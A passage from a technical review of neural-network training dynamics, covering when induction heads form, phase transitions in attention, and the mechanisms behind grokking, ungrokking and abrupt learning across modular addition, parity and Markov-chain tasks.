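Multiplying by BC gives the number of tokens, e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38. The table shows what the law gives for three settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps until formation | Tokens until formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer training steps but more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Most runs used a single random seed, but six settings repeated with two more seeds gave similar times. The timing is less exact for heads that formed late, because checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million.

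The law may not apply to the models of Olsson and colleagues. With a context of 512 tokens, it predicts formation at 2.5 billion tokens only if each batch holds about 14,000 sequences. It also seems at odds with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier. However, Aoyama and colleagues measured the attention of a single head, while Baherwani and colleagues measured whether the model's top answer was right. Aoyama and colleagues found that correct answers always came a little after the change in attention, and larger models might need less time between the two.

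Longer contexts speed up the formation of induction heads here, but slow it down in Muşat and colleagues' proof and Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context adds distractors, which make the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text also gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated word pairs to learn from. In synthetic tasks that keep the amount of repetition fixed, a longer context may only add distractors.

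Repetition decides whether the heads form at all. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where pairs seldom recur, they did not. To study this, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the statistics of real word pairs and controlled two quantities. One was how often a token A returns after an earlier A B. The other was how often B then follows again. Predicted attention to the correct token reaches half its maximum when

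reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

For an induction head to form when 10% of tokens are repeats of an earlier token A, the token B that followed A before has to follow it again about 37% of the time. If only 1% of tokens are such repeats, B has to follow about 89% of the time. How reliably a pair repeats matters more than how often, because copying B is useful only if it is usually right.

### A jump with softmax, a gentler change with linear attention

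Physicists call a change first-order if a system jumps from one state to another, as when ice melts, and second-order if the system begins to change at a definite point but does so continuously. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, worked out which description fits the first half of the induction circuit, the head that copies the previous token. They trained one attention layer to output, at each position, the token one place earlier. They then used a Bayesian calculation to derive how probable each attention pattern is, given the training data and a preference for small weights. This identifies the most probable pattern but does not describe how training reaches it.

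The calculation reduces the attention pattern to a mixture of two simpler patterns, equal attention to every position and attention to the previous position only. Softmax attention has two competing solutions, one near each of these patterns. As the amount of training data grows, the second solution becomes better, and the favoured pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying. In the experiments, this happened at around 300 training sequences, with a sudden drop in loss.

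With linear attention, by contrast, the model had moved continuously by 100 sequences from ignoring the context to attending to all of it equally, which gave it information about which tokens occur but not where. The loss then levelled off, and the copying pattern sharpened gradually with more data. Networks trained with Adam closely matched both predictions.

The theory predicts a jump as the training set grows, with a separate model trained at each size. It therefore doesn't conflict with the sudden drops that Gopalani and Hu found during training in linear attention. Lavie and colleagues argue that no observable quantity signals a first-order change before it happens. That may hold as data are added, but during a single run, the clamping experiments and Gopalani and Hu's attention measure both show parts of a circuit improving before the loss drops. The theory covers only one head in one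 layer with random tokens, and Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the next step.

### Why this isn't grokking, and when it could be

The language-model experiments are close to online training, so a long train-test gap cannot arise. Aoyama and colleagues used each token once, and the proof by Muşat and colleagues uses the average loss over all possible sequences.

Singh and colleagues' task is more informative because its data were limited. It had 78,400 different training sequences (50 × 49 ordered pairs of characters, two choices of query and 16 permitted pairs of labels), which the model could in principle have memorised. Instead, the loss on characters and label combinations it had never seen fell along with the training loss. Limited data alone therefore doesn't produce grokking. There also has to be an easier way to fit the training examples than learning the general rule,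 and random labels remove the most obvious one.

Nguyen and Reddy restored that shortcut. They used a fixed list of K items, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1, and trained on sequences of 100 labelled items followed by a query that repeats one of them. A network can answer by finding the query's earlier copy in the sequence and reading off its label, or by memorising the label of every item on the list. Only the first method works for new items. Because each token already combines an item with its label, the network needs only one attention layer and no previous-token head.

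With far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorised the labels and didn't learn to use the context. With far more, it learned to use the context and memorised little. Near 10,000, it almost always did one or the other, depending on the random seed. On the tests with new items, accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then jumped.

The explanation is a race between the attention head and the feed-forward network. Nguyen and Reddy describe the head with two numbers, β for how strongly it attends to the matching item and w for how strongly it passes on the label. Early in training these follow

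dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β,

where N is the number of labelled items in the sequence. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward network still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on what that network has memorised. Without the c₂ term, these are the equations that gave a plateau in the simplified attention model of Zucchet and colleagues.

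At the start, the feed-forward network predicts labels at chance and c₁ is about 0.5, so with N = 100 the head learns at a rate of about 0.005. As the network memorises, c₁ falls and the head learns more slowly. If the network gives every training item's correct label a probability of 99%, training accuracy is already 100%, c₁ is 0.01, and the head learns at a fiftieth of its original rate. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that the head never forms if memorisation is almost perfect before the head appears, but always forms eventually, however slowly, if the network can't memorise the list perfectly.

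That second case could look like grokking. The model would answer well on its training items early but on new items only much later, after training on the small remaining loss had formed the attention head. This requires narrow conditions. The list must be short enough for the model to memorise it before the head forms, but the list must also be long enough, or the feed-forward network small enough, that memorisation leaves some loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's runs with short lists, the models did not learn to use the context.

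Regularisation can also push a network from generalising to memorising, the reverse of grokking. When Nguyen and Reddy penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the feed-forward network and trained for much longer, the network learned to use the context but gradually lost the ability, and its accuracy on new items fell back to chance. In Power and colleagues' grokking experiments, by contrast, weight decay helped the network generalise.

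## Why grokking delays test performance after training is solved

In grokking, something must keep changing the model after it fits its training examples, when the gradient from the training loss is usually small. Modular addition is the best-understood case because researchers have worked out which method the model ends up using and can track it as it forms.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons to add pairs of numbers. They trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step is one epoch. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

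Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Four more runs with different random seeds also grokked. All five runs had memorised their training pairs by about epoch 1,400 but generalised at different times.

The finished model adds numbers modulo 113 by turning them into angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the attention and feed-forward layers combine these values for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output layer then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113. The model adds up these scores for several values of k, called key frequencies, which in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single frequency separates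 the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1, but with k = 35 the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the model's output scores. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. In the other four runs, which used three or four key frequencies each, deleting all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

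### Progress that the loss curves don't show

Nanda and colleagues used the same deletions to track the model during training. They wrote its scores as a sum of waves in a and b, and computed two progress measures:

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant, and deletes the rest. It falls as the Fourier method becomes able to solve the task.
- Excluded loss deletes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs, where it shows how well the model would do without the Fourier method. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect them.

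These measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls along with the training loss | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses are both flat, but the model gradually relies less on memorised answers and more on the Fourier method for the training pairs. Test performance is still poor because the memorised part of the model adds wrong scores on new pairs. It improves suddenly during cleanup, when the model loses that part. By then, most of the Fourier method is already in place.

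The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. With these settings, a weight that received no gradient would shrink about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The small gradient from the training loss must therefore have kept rebuilding the memorising weights, which disappeared only as the Fourier method replaced them.

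Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished model's key frequencies to compute these measures, and they say they cannot predict when a model will generalise.

### Why weight decay favours the general method

If both methods answer the training pairs correctly, something other than training accuracy must favour the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general method gets the same result with smaller weights. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the score it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

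Weight decay pushes a model's weights down during training, while the cross-entropy gradient pushes them up because the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score grows. Suppose the model contains a general circuit that contributes w_G to the correct answer's score and a memorising circuit that contributes w_M. On a training example, both circuits support the correct answer, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Training can therefore lower the total weight penalty, without raising the cross-entropy, by shifting some of that sum to the circuit that needs less weight to produce the same score.

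On a new example, the generalising circuit supports the right answer with score w_G, while the memorising circuit may support a wrong answer with score w_M. The model is right only when w_G is larger than w_M, so a gradual shift from the memorising circuit to the generalising one can produce an abrupt jump in test accuracy.

Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. Grokking occurred when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made it less efficient than the memorising table, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When the two tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. So efficiency explains why the model eventually switches, and the difference in learning speed explains why it memorises first.

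### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores, whereas a general circuit can handle new examples without changing. Varma and colleagues infer that the two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below that size and the general circuit above it.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compares the parameter norm that memorising and general models need on addition modulo 113. The paper trained the memorising models on random labels, which leave nothing else to learn. For the general models, it trained on large datasets and kept models in which more than 95% of the size of the output scores came from the Fourier method. To reach a given score, memorising models needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while general models needed the same norm at every size.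 The results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising models were more efficient than general ones, so the critical dataset size, above which the general method is more efficient, differs from run to run.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicts ungrokking, in which a model that has already generalised loses the ability. The researchers trained models on all the input pairs, then on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay penalises the memorising and generalising circuits in the same proportion. Ungrokking differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which new training examples overwrite what a model knew, because every example in the subset was consistent with the rule the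 model forgot.

Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, a delayed improvement that stops at middling test accuracy because the two circuits are almost equally efficient. They trained 200 models on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12–16% of the table. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, and one example reached 83% test accuracy. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully. The researchers expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for ungrokking.

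Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why general circuits develop more slowly than memorizing ones, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### When a low loss stops attention from learning

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, explain the slow development of the general method through attention. As in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the feed-forward layers can memorise the training examples first, which brings the loss close to zero and leaves attention with almost no gradient. They proved that the gradient for the attention score at position j is limited by the loss:

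|∂L/∂ℓ_j| ≤ 2 L_f ‖W_V‖ √(2L).

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ_j is the attention score, ‖W_V‖ is the size of the value weights, and L_f measures how strongly the feed-forward layers' output responds to changes in their input. If the loss falls by a factor of 100, this upper limit falls by a factor of 10.

On this account, weight decay ends the stall by weakening the memorising weights until they no longer fit the training examples so well. The loss rises slightly, the gradient for attention recovers, and the head learns which tokens matter. Hidajat and colleagues estimate the wait as

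(2/λ) ln(‖θ_mem‖ / r_max),

where λ is the effective rate of weight decay, ‖θ_mem‖ is the size of the feed-forward weights after memorisation, and r_max is the largest size at which the model can still generalise. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

They call this a strict lower bound, but they assume only that the optimiser shrinks the weights at least this fast when the gradient is negligible, so the formula is safer to read as an estimate of how the delay scales. It also leaves out the small gradient that rebuilds the memorising weights, which must have mattered in Nanda and colleagues' run.

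Hidajat and colleagues tested the account on addition modulo 113. After memorisation, the gradient for the attention weights fell by orders of magnitude, and attention moved close to the correct pattern before test accuracy rose. They then added a loss penalty that pulls attention towards the correct tokens regardless of the training loss. A stronger penalty made the model generalise earlier, and the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength until it reached a minimum.

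In further experiments, they controlled attention and the size of the feed-forward weights separately. When they held the weights at a suitable size but forced attention onto irrelevant tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance. With correct attention and uncontrolled weights, the model improved but didn't generalise fully, so it needed both. This differs from the moving-window sum, where Gopalani and Hu removed the plateau by supplying trained attention without any weight decay.

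Several things limit how much of the delay this account can explain. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so much smaller gradients need not produce much smaller steps. Irrelevant tokens also can't be the main obstacle in every grokking run. Nanda and colleagues used the input "a b =", which contains only one token besides the two numbers, and their model still took about 10,000 epochs to generalise. Attention in their finished model also did more than select the right positions, because the weights of two heads varied with a and b and helped compute the products that the Fourier method needs. The proofs of Hidajat and colleagues cover only models with one layer and one head.

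### Training loss after accuracy reaches 100%

A model can also keep learning from the small training loss that remains. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes a two-layer transformer trained without weight decay on half of the table for addition modulo 97. Its training loss fell tenfold after training accuracy reached 100%.

The paper explains the delay by comparing the weight settings that give a low loss on the training pairs with those that give a low loss on the held-out pairs. If the two sets overlap only partly, a model can reach the first without reaching the second. Further training keeps lowering the loss within the first set and may eventually move the model into the overlap.

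That further movement doesn't always lead to generalisation. The researchers changed the split so that each pair (a, b) was in the same half as its mirror image (b, a), while keeping the training set about the same size. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, the model fitted the training pairs but never generalised. Grokking returned when the researchers reduced the share of mirror pairs kept together from 70% to 60%.

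They suggest measuring the data by coverage, the share of unordered pairs that appear in the training set in at least one order. A random half of the table covers about 75%, and the symmetric split covers 50%. Grokking returned at between 65% and 68% coverage in the mirror-pair experiment, and between 64% and 70% when they varied the size of a random training set.

This threshold can't be universal, because the model that Nanda and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 1 generalised from a random 30% of the table, which covers only about 51% of the unordered pairs. The two studies also differ in modulus, architecture and dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. Still, the result is what one would expect if stronger regularisation (pressure towards simpler or smaller weights) lets a model generalise from less data.

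### Features that change under a flat training loss

Test performance can improve while the training loss stays nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 768 pairs for training and 193 for testing. They chose a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000 before starting the 20 runs they report. In every run, the network got all the training pairs right throughout the window and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

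The loss in this window was about 1.5, which is high for a model with perfect training accuracy. The model typically assigned the correct answer a probability of only about 22%, but this was still higher than the probability of any of the other 30 answers. This flat stretch differs from the one in most grokking runs, where the training loss is near zero.

The hidden layer improved before the network's answers did. At intervals during training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the current hidden features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy by step 6,500 in every run, while the network's own output layer took until at least step 9,600. Over the window, the share of the hidden layer's variation that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 11.5%.

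The weights kept changing while the loss was flat because of the training method. Each update has a fixed length, however small the gradient is, and weight decay also shrinks the weights.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. In all ten runs, test accuracy rose to at least 99.9%, and the model classified every training pair correctly at each check during the rise. The training loss went up by a median of 33% as the model generalised. This increase depended on a setting that slowly reduced the scale of the output scores. When they held the scale fixed, the training loss fell instead. The experiments show that a model can generalise under a flat or rising training loss, but they used special updates and tuned settings, so they don't establish that this is typical.

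These results fit the different loss curves in the earlier runs. Without regularisation, the cross-entropy loss can keep falling as the output scores grow. With weight decay, it can level off at a positive value while the model replaces one method with another, as happened in Nanda and colleagues' run.

### Grokking without weight decay

The evidence on whether grokking needs weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found that less weight decay made grokking take significantly longer, and that their models did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. But Power and colleagues' best-known run generalised without weight decay, as did the run in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*.

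Several differences could explain this. The latter run used dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the activations during training and is itself a form of regularisation. Both runs that generalised trained on half the table, while Nanda and colleagues used 30%. Training time matters too, because Power and colleagues' model took so long to generalise that a shorter run would have looked like a failure to grok.

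Other researchers have proposed causes that don't rely on weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues suggest that the delay could occur as a network moves from "lazy" training, in which it fits its examples without learning new features, to "rich" training, in which it learns them.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) discusses another proposal, which concerns numerical precision. Without weight decay, the output scores can grow until the computer can no longer represent the remaining loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed loss on an example with 113 possible answers can round to exactly zero once the correct score is about 21 higher than the others. The tiny gradient that might have led the model to generalise can then disappear as well. So when a model fails to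 grok without weight decay, the cause may sometimes be rounding rather than the lack of any force towards the general method.

Another candidate explanation is the slingshot effect, in which adaptive optimisers such as Adam cause sudden spikes in the training loss late in training. Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 that grokking almost always occurred near the start of these spikes, and suggested that the spikes act as a hidden form of regularisation. However, spikes also appeared with the symmetric split, where the model never generalised, so they are not sufficient to cause grokking.

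Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself slightly favour the general method, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay without always preventing grokking, but they did not test this idea.

### The forces in the two stalls

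The model with two multiplied weights, u and v, shows how the two stalls differ. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight times the error, 1 − uv. Now suppose the model has also memorised its training examples, and that memorisation supplies a share m of the correct output on those examples but nothing on new ones. If weight decay shrinks each weight at the rate k, then

du/dt = v(1 − m − uv) − ku,

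and the same equation holds for v with u and v swapped. While u and v are small and equal, they grow at the rate 1 − m − k.

Without memorisation, m is 0 and the model goes through the plateau seen in abrupt learning, where the error is large but the gradient for the part it hasn't learned is weak. Weight decay lengthens this plateau. At a strength of k = 0.2, it reduces the growth rate from 1 to 0.8, which makes the plateau about a quarter longer. If k is above 1, the weights never grow away from zero.

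With m = 0.99, the error on the training examples is only 0.01, so u and v grow at most a hundredth as fast, and they stop growing once uv reaches 0.01 unless m falls. Weight decay still shrinks u and v, but it also weakens memorisation, which leaves some error for them to learn from. The general method keeps growing only if that error is larger than k, which depends on how large the weights must be to maintain the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues compare the efficiency of memorising and generalising in this sense.

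Without weight decay, a squared-error model like this one could stop improving once memorisation had removed the training error. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so a small gradient always remains and can still change the model, as in the run where the training loss kept falling.

| | Abrupt learning | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training examples | Large | Small |
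| Why the missing part learns slowly | It affects the output little until other parts have learned | Memorised answers have removed most of the error |
| What moves the model | The gradient, which grows as the parts strengthen each other | Weight decay, the small remaining loss, or both |
| Effect of weight decay | Not needed, and can lengthen the wait | Usually shortens the wait |
| Effect of supplying the right attention | Removes the plateau in the moving-window sum | Speeds up generalisation, but the feed-forward weights also have to be a suitable size |

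A general method may still develop slowly for the same reason in both stalls, with memorisation adding a further delay in grokking. In their simulation, Varma and colleagues made the general circuit slow to learn by writing its strength as the product of two smaller weights, one of which started close to zero. The same mechanism delays learning in the two-weight model. In a real transformer, the Fourier method also needs several parts to work together, because the embedding, the middle layers and the output layer must all use the same frequencies. But Varma and colleagues built the slow start into their simulation, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism is why the Fourier method forms slowly.

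## The same task trained on unlimited and on limited data

Abrupt learning and grokking usually appear in experiments that differ in task, model and training settings as well as data. A cleaner comparison changes only the number of training examples. Nanda and colleagues made this comparison for three tasks in an appendix to their study of modular addition. When the model trained on new examples at every step, the training and test losses dropped suddenly and together. When it trained repeatedly on the same few hundred examples, it grokked.

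### Three tasks with fresh and with limited data

- Five-digit addition: a one-layer transformer adds two random five-digit numbers and writes the six digits of the answer. There are about 10 billion possible pairs.
- Repeated subsequences: a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers reads random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice, such as 8, 3, 1, 9 in the sequence 7, 2, 8, 3, 1, 9, 3, 8, 3, 1, 9, 9, 2, 5. It has to predict the repeated tokens.
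- Skip trigrams: a one-layer transformer without feed-forward layers reads tokens from 0 to 19, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and has to output that one.

The learning rate and weight decay were the same as for modular addition. With fresh data, the training and test losses coincided in all three tasks, and each task had at least one sudden drop. In five-digit addition, the average loss fell in several small drops because the model learned the six output digits at different times. The loss began to fall at about step 150 for the first digit and about step 270 for the second, but the two drops overlapped and looked like one in the average.

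In the repeated-subsequence task, the sudden drop in loss came when induction heads formed. Neither of the circuit's two heads helps much on its own. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the circuit starts to form because a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens already passes on a little information about the previous token.

They then restricted the addition model to 700 pairs of numbers and the other two models to 512 sequences each. In every case the training and test losses separated clearly, and the test loss later dropped sharply. The 700 pairs are 0.000007% of the possible pairs, whereas the modular-addition model trained on 30% of its table. Grokking therefore doesn't require training on a large share of all possible inputs.

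For the repeated-subsequence and skip-trigram tasks, Nanda and colleagues conclude that restricting the data is "necessary and sufficient for grokking". Their runs support "necessary" better than "sufficient", because the paper reports only one limited dataset size per task and every run used weight decay. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size implies that a model trained on far fewer examples would memorise them and never generalise, so the limit on the data has to fall within a certain range for grokking to occur.

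### Which kinds of regularisation work

The evidence on regularisation comes from modular addition. Nanda and colleagues varied weight decay and also tried replacing it with dropout or with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss. They saw grokking with dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but never with the ℓ1 penalty, which they tried at three strengths with three random seeds each.

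Their tentative explanation is that weight decay and dropout push a network to spread a computation over many neurons, as the Fourier method for modular addition requires, while an ℓ1 penalty pushes the network to use few. If so, regularisation helps a model grok only when it favours the general method that the task requires. Nobody tested these alternatives on the other three tasks, where a different penalty might work.

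### Learning a parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found a similar contrast with parities. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of k particular bits are 1. The network has to find which k bits matter, and with n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets. As in binary addition, using only some of the right bits gives no better accuracy than guessing.

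In the main experiments, the networks saw new examples at every step. Almost every type of network tested, including a simplified transformer, made no visible progress for a long time and then improved rapidly. The exceptions were wide two-layer networks with polynomial activation functions, whose error fell from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the long wait happens because training is a random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first guess than on any particular later one, but in a million trials on a small version of the problem, no network succeeded near the start. Networks that began with the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples.

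The researchers proved that in an idealised network, which multiplies several weighted sums together, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before the network solves the task, even though the gradient strengthens the right bits throughout. The same kind of hidden growth occurs in the example of two multiplied weights.

Networks trained on parity with few examples showed grokking. Barak and colleagues present those experiments as preliminary, so they are weaker evidence than the runs with fresh data.

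### One model that produces both curves

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, used a model simple enough to show what limited data change. They based it on parity learning, where Merrill and colleagues had in 2023 traced grokking to competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, one useful input εy, and d random inputs z that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

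f = uv × εy + w · z.

The number θ = εuv measures how much the model has learned to use the useful input, and it is 1 when the model relies on that input completely. The weights w can only memorise, by using chance correlations between the random inputs and the labels in the training set.

When ε is small, the memorising weights settle quickly and θ grows slowly. Under gradient flow, θ then follows

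dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and q is the share of the squared error that memorisation leaves behind. For a training set of n examples, with n larger than d, q is roughly 1 − d/n.

With unlimited data, the accidental correlations vanish and q is 1. If the model starts with no weight on the random inputs and is trained without weight decay, the training and test losses both stay near 0.5 until θ has grown, then fall together, as in abrupt learning. With 400 examples and 360 random inputs, q is about 0.1. Memorisation cuts the training loss from 0.5 to about 0.05 early on, and θ then grows a tenth as fast as it would with unlimited data.

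Test accuracy lags further behind because the memorising weights add noise to every new prediction. In this example, test accuracy is about 63% when θ is 0.5 and reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. The noise fades as θ approaches 1 because the model has less left to memorise.

Weight decay isn't necessary here, and too much of it prevents generalisation. Setting dθ/dt to zero shows that θ levels off at 1 − λ/(εq). With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, θ can reach 0.83 only if λ is below about 0.00017. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations, the model reached 95% test accuracy without weight decay but not with λ = 0.001.

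When there are fewer training examples than random inputs, memorisation can remove all the training error. Without weight decay, q is then zero and θ never grows beyond its starting value. The model differs greatly from a transformer because it already has the useful input and only needs to amplify it, whereas a network learning a parity also has to discover which bits matter.

### A limited number of tasks

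A model that sees new sequences at every step can still have something to memorise if those sequences come from a fixed set of sources. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Before training, they drew K such tables, each for 10 states. They generated every training sequence from one of these K chains and tested the model on chains it had never seen.

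The model can predict the next state by counting how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised transition table, which works only for those K chains.

With a large number of chains, the model first predicts from the overall frequency of each state and ignores the current state. The loss plateaus, then drops abruptly when an induction head forms and the model starts to count pairs. The drop came at about the same time for every K above roughly 94.

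| Number of chains | What the model learns after the overall frequencies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains and does not generalise |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | It counts pairs and generalises, but later memorises the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It counts pairs and keeps generalising |

The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head forms before the model memorises the chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head without changing the model's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the model the identity of the chain behind each sequence, memorisation became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold. In runs with 94 chains and 64 different random seeds, the induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 training steps.

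The upper threshold is less certain because the training loss keeps falling slowly, so a run that still generalises might memorise if trained for longer. Gibson and colleagues estimated the threshold from how long the model generalised before its training loss fell below the level that counting alone can reach. This time grows in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would be about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000.

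With between 94 and 7,000 chains, the model generalises first and memorises afterwards, the reverse of grokking. A model that has memorised the K tables needs only a short stretch of a sequence to predict well, so memorising lowers the training loss below what counting can achieve. Memorising has no such advantage in modular addition, where both methods can fit the training examples. Limited data can therefore produce a train-test gap without causing grokking.

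### Dense and sparse sampling in a linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network on a task with two patterns. When the network got stuck after learning only one of them, it had a large train-test gap with 25 training samples but not with 512.

Weight decay and the depth of the network together create the trap. Suppose a pattern's strength is the product of three equal weights of size s. When s is small, learning the pattern lowers the error in proportion to s³, but weight decay adds a penalty in proportion to s². The loss therefore rises before it falls, which creates a barrier the network has to cross. In a two-layer network, both effects are proportional to s², so there is no barrier. The saddle point in the earlier example of two multiplied weights has no barrier either.

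According to Ersoy and Wiesner, random variation between batches eventually pushes the network over the barrier. Their theory predicts that the logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. They tested this at five learning rates, with a fixed batch size of 64 and 50 seeds per rate, and found a close fit.

The difference between the dense and sparse runs can't be attributed to the amount of data alone, because the sparse run also used much weaker regularisation and a slightly higher learning rate. Both runs used a batch size of 64, so each batch in the 25-sample run could have contained the whole training set. In that case the batches would have been identical unless sampling was with replacement. Batch noise can't explain the modular-addition run, because every step used all the training pairs.

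### Three views of how the two are related

Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as a phase transition that happens when data are limited and training includes regularisation. By a phase transition they mean a quick change from being bad at something to being good at it. Some property of the task makes the general method hard to reach, so with plenty of data the model stays bad at the task until it finds that method. With limited data it memorises first, until regularisation moves it to the general method.

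They also use "grokking" only for runs in which the training and test losses first diverge. The three tasks and the parity experiments fit this view well, because each shows a sudden drop in loss when trained on fresh data and grokking when trained on few examples.

Gopalani and Hu treat abrupt learning and grokking as separate categories because online training uses fresh data, so the model has no fixed training set to memorise. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues, who also find no grokking with fresh data. The two curves have different names under this definition, but the general method could still be slow to form for the same reason in both.

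Ersoy and Wiesner think "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. They also argue that memorisation isn't essential to grokking, since their linear network cannot memorise its noisy training samples. In a task with many patterns, a model that has learned some of them and is stuck on the rest could look as if it had memorised. What researchers call memorisation and generalisation would then be partial and complete progress through the same series of steps.

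### Grokking with nothing hard to find

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that grokking can occur in a model that has no hard-to-reach general method to find, so grokking doesn't require one. The model multiplies its inputs by a single set of weights and adds up the results. It learns to copy a "teacher" of the same form from a fixed set of random inputs. The main version uses no weight decay.

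The delay arises because a finite set of random inputs varies more in some directions than in others. The model learns slowly in directions where the training inputs vary little. Errors in those directions hardly affect the training loss, but they count fully on new inputs. If ν is the variance of the training inputs in a given direction, η the learning rate and t the number of steps, the two losses are

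training loss = average of ν exp(−4ηνt)

test loss = average of exp(−4ηνt),

where each average is over all directions. Both losses fall steadily from the beginning, with the test loss behind.

The jump appears only in accuracy. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, so accuracy climbs steeply when the loss falls past a certain level. The table shows the results of their equations for 1,000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001.

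| Training examples | Steps to 95% training accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 270 | about 300 |
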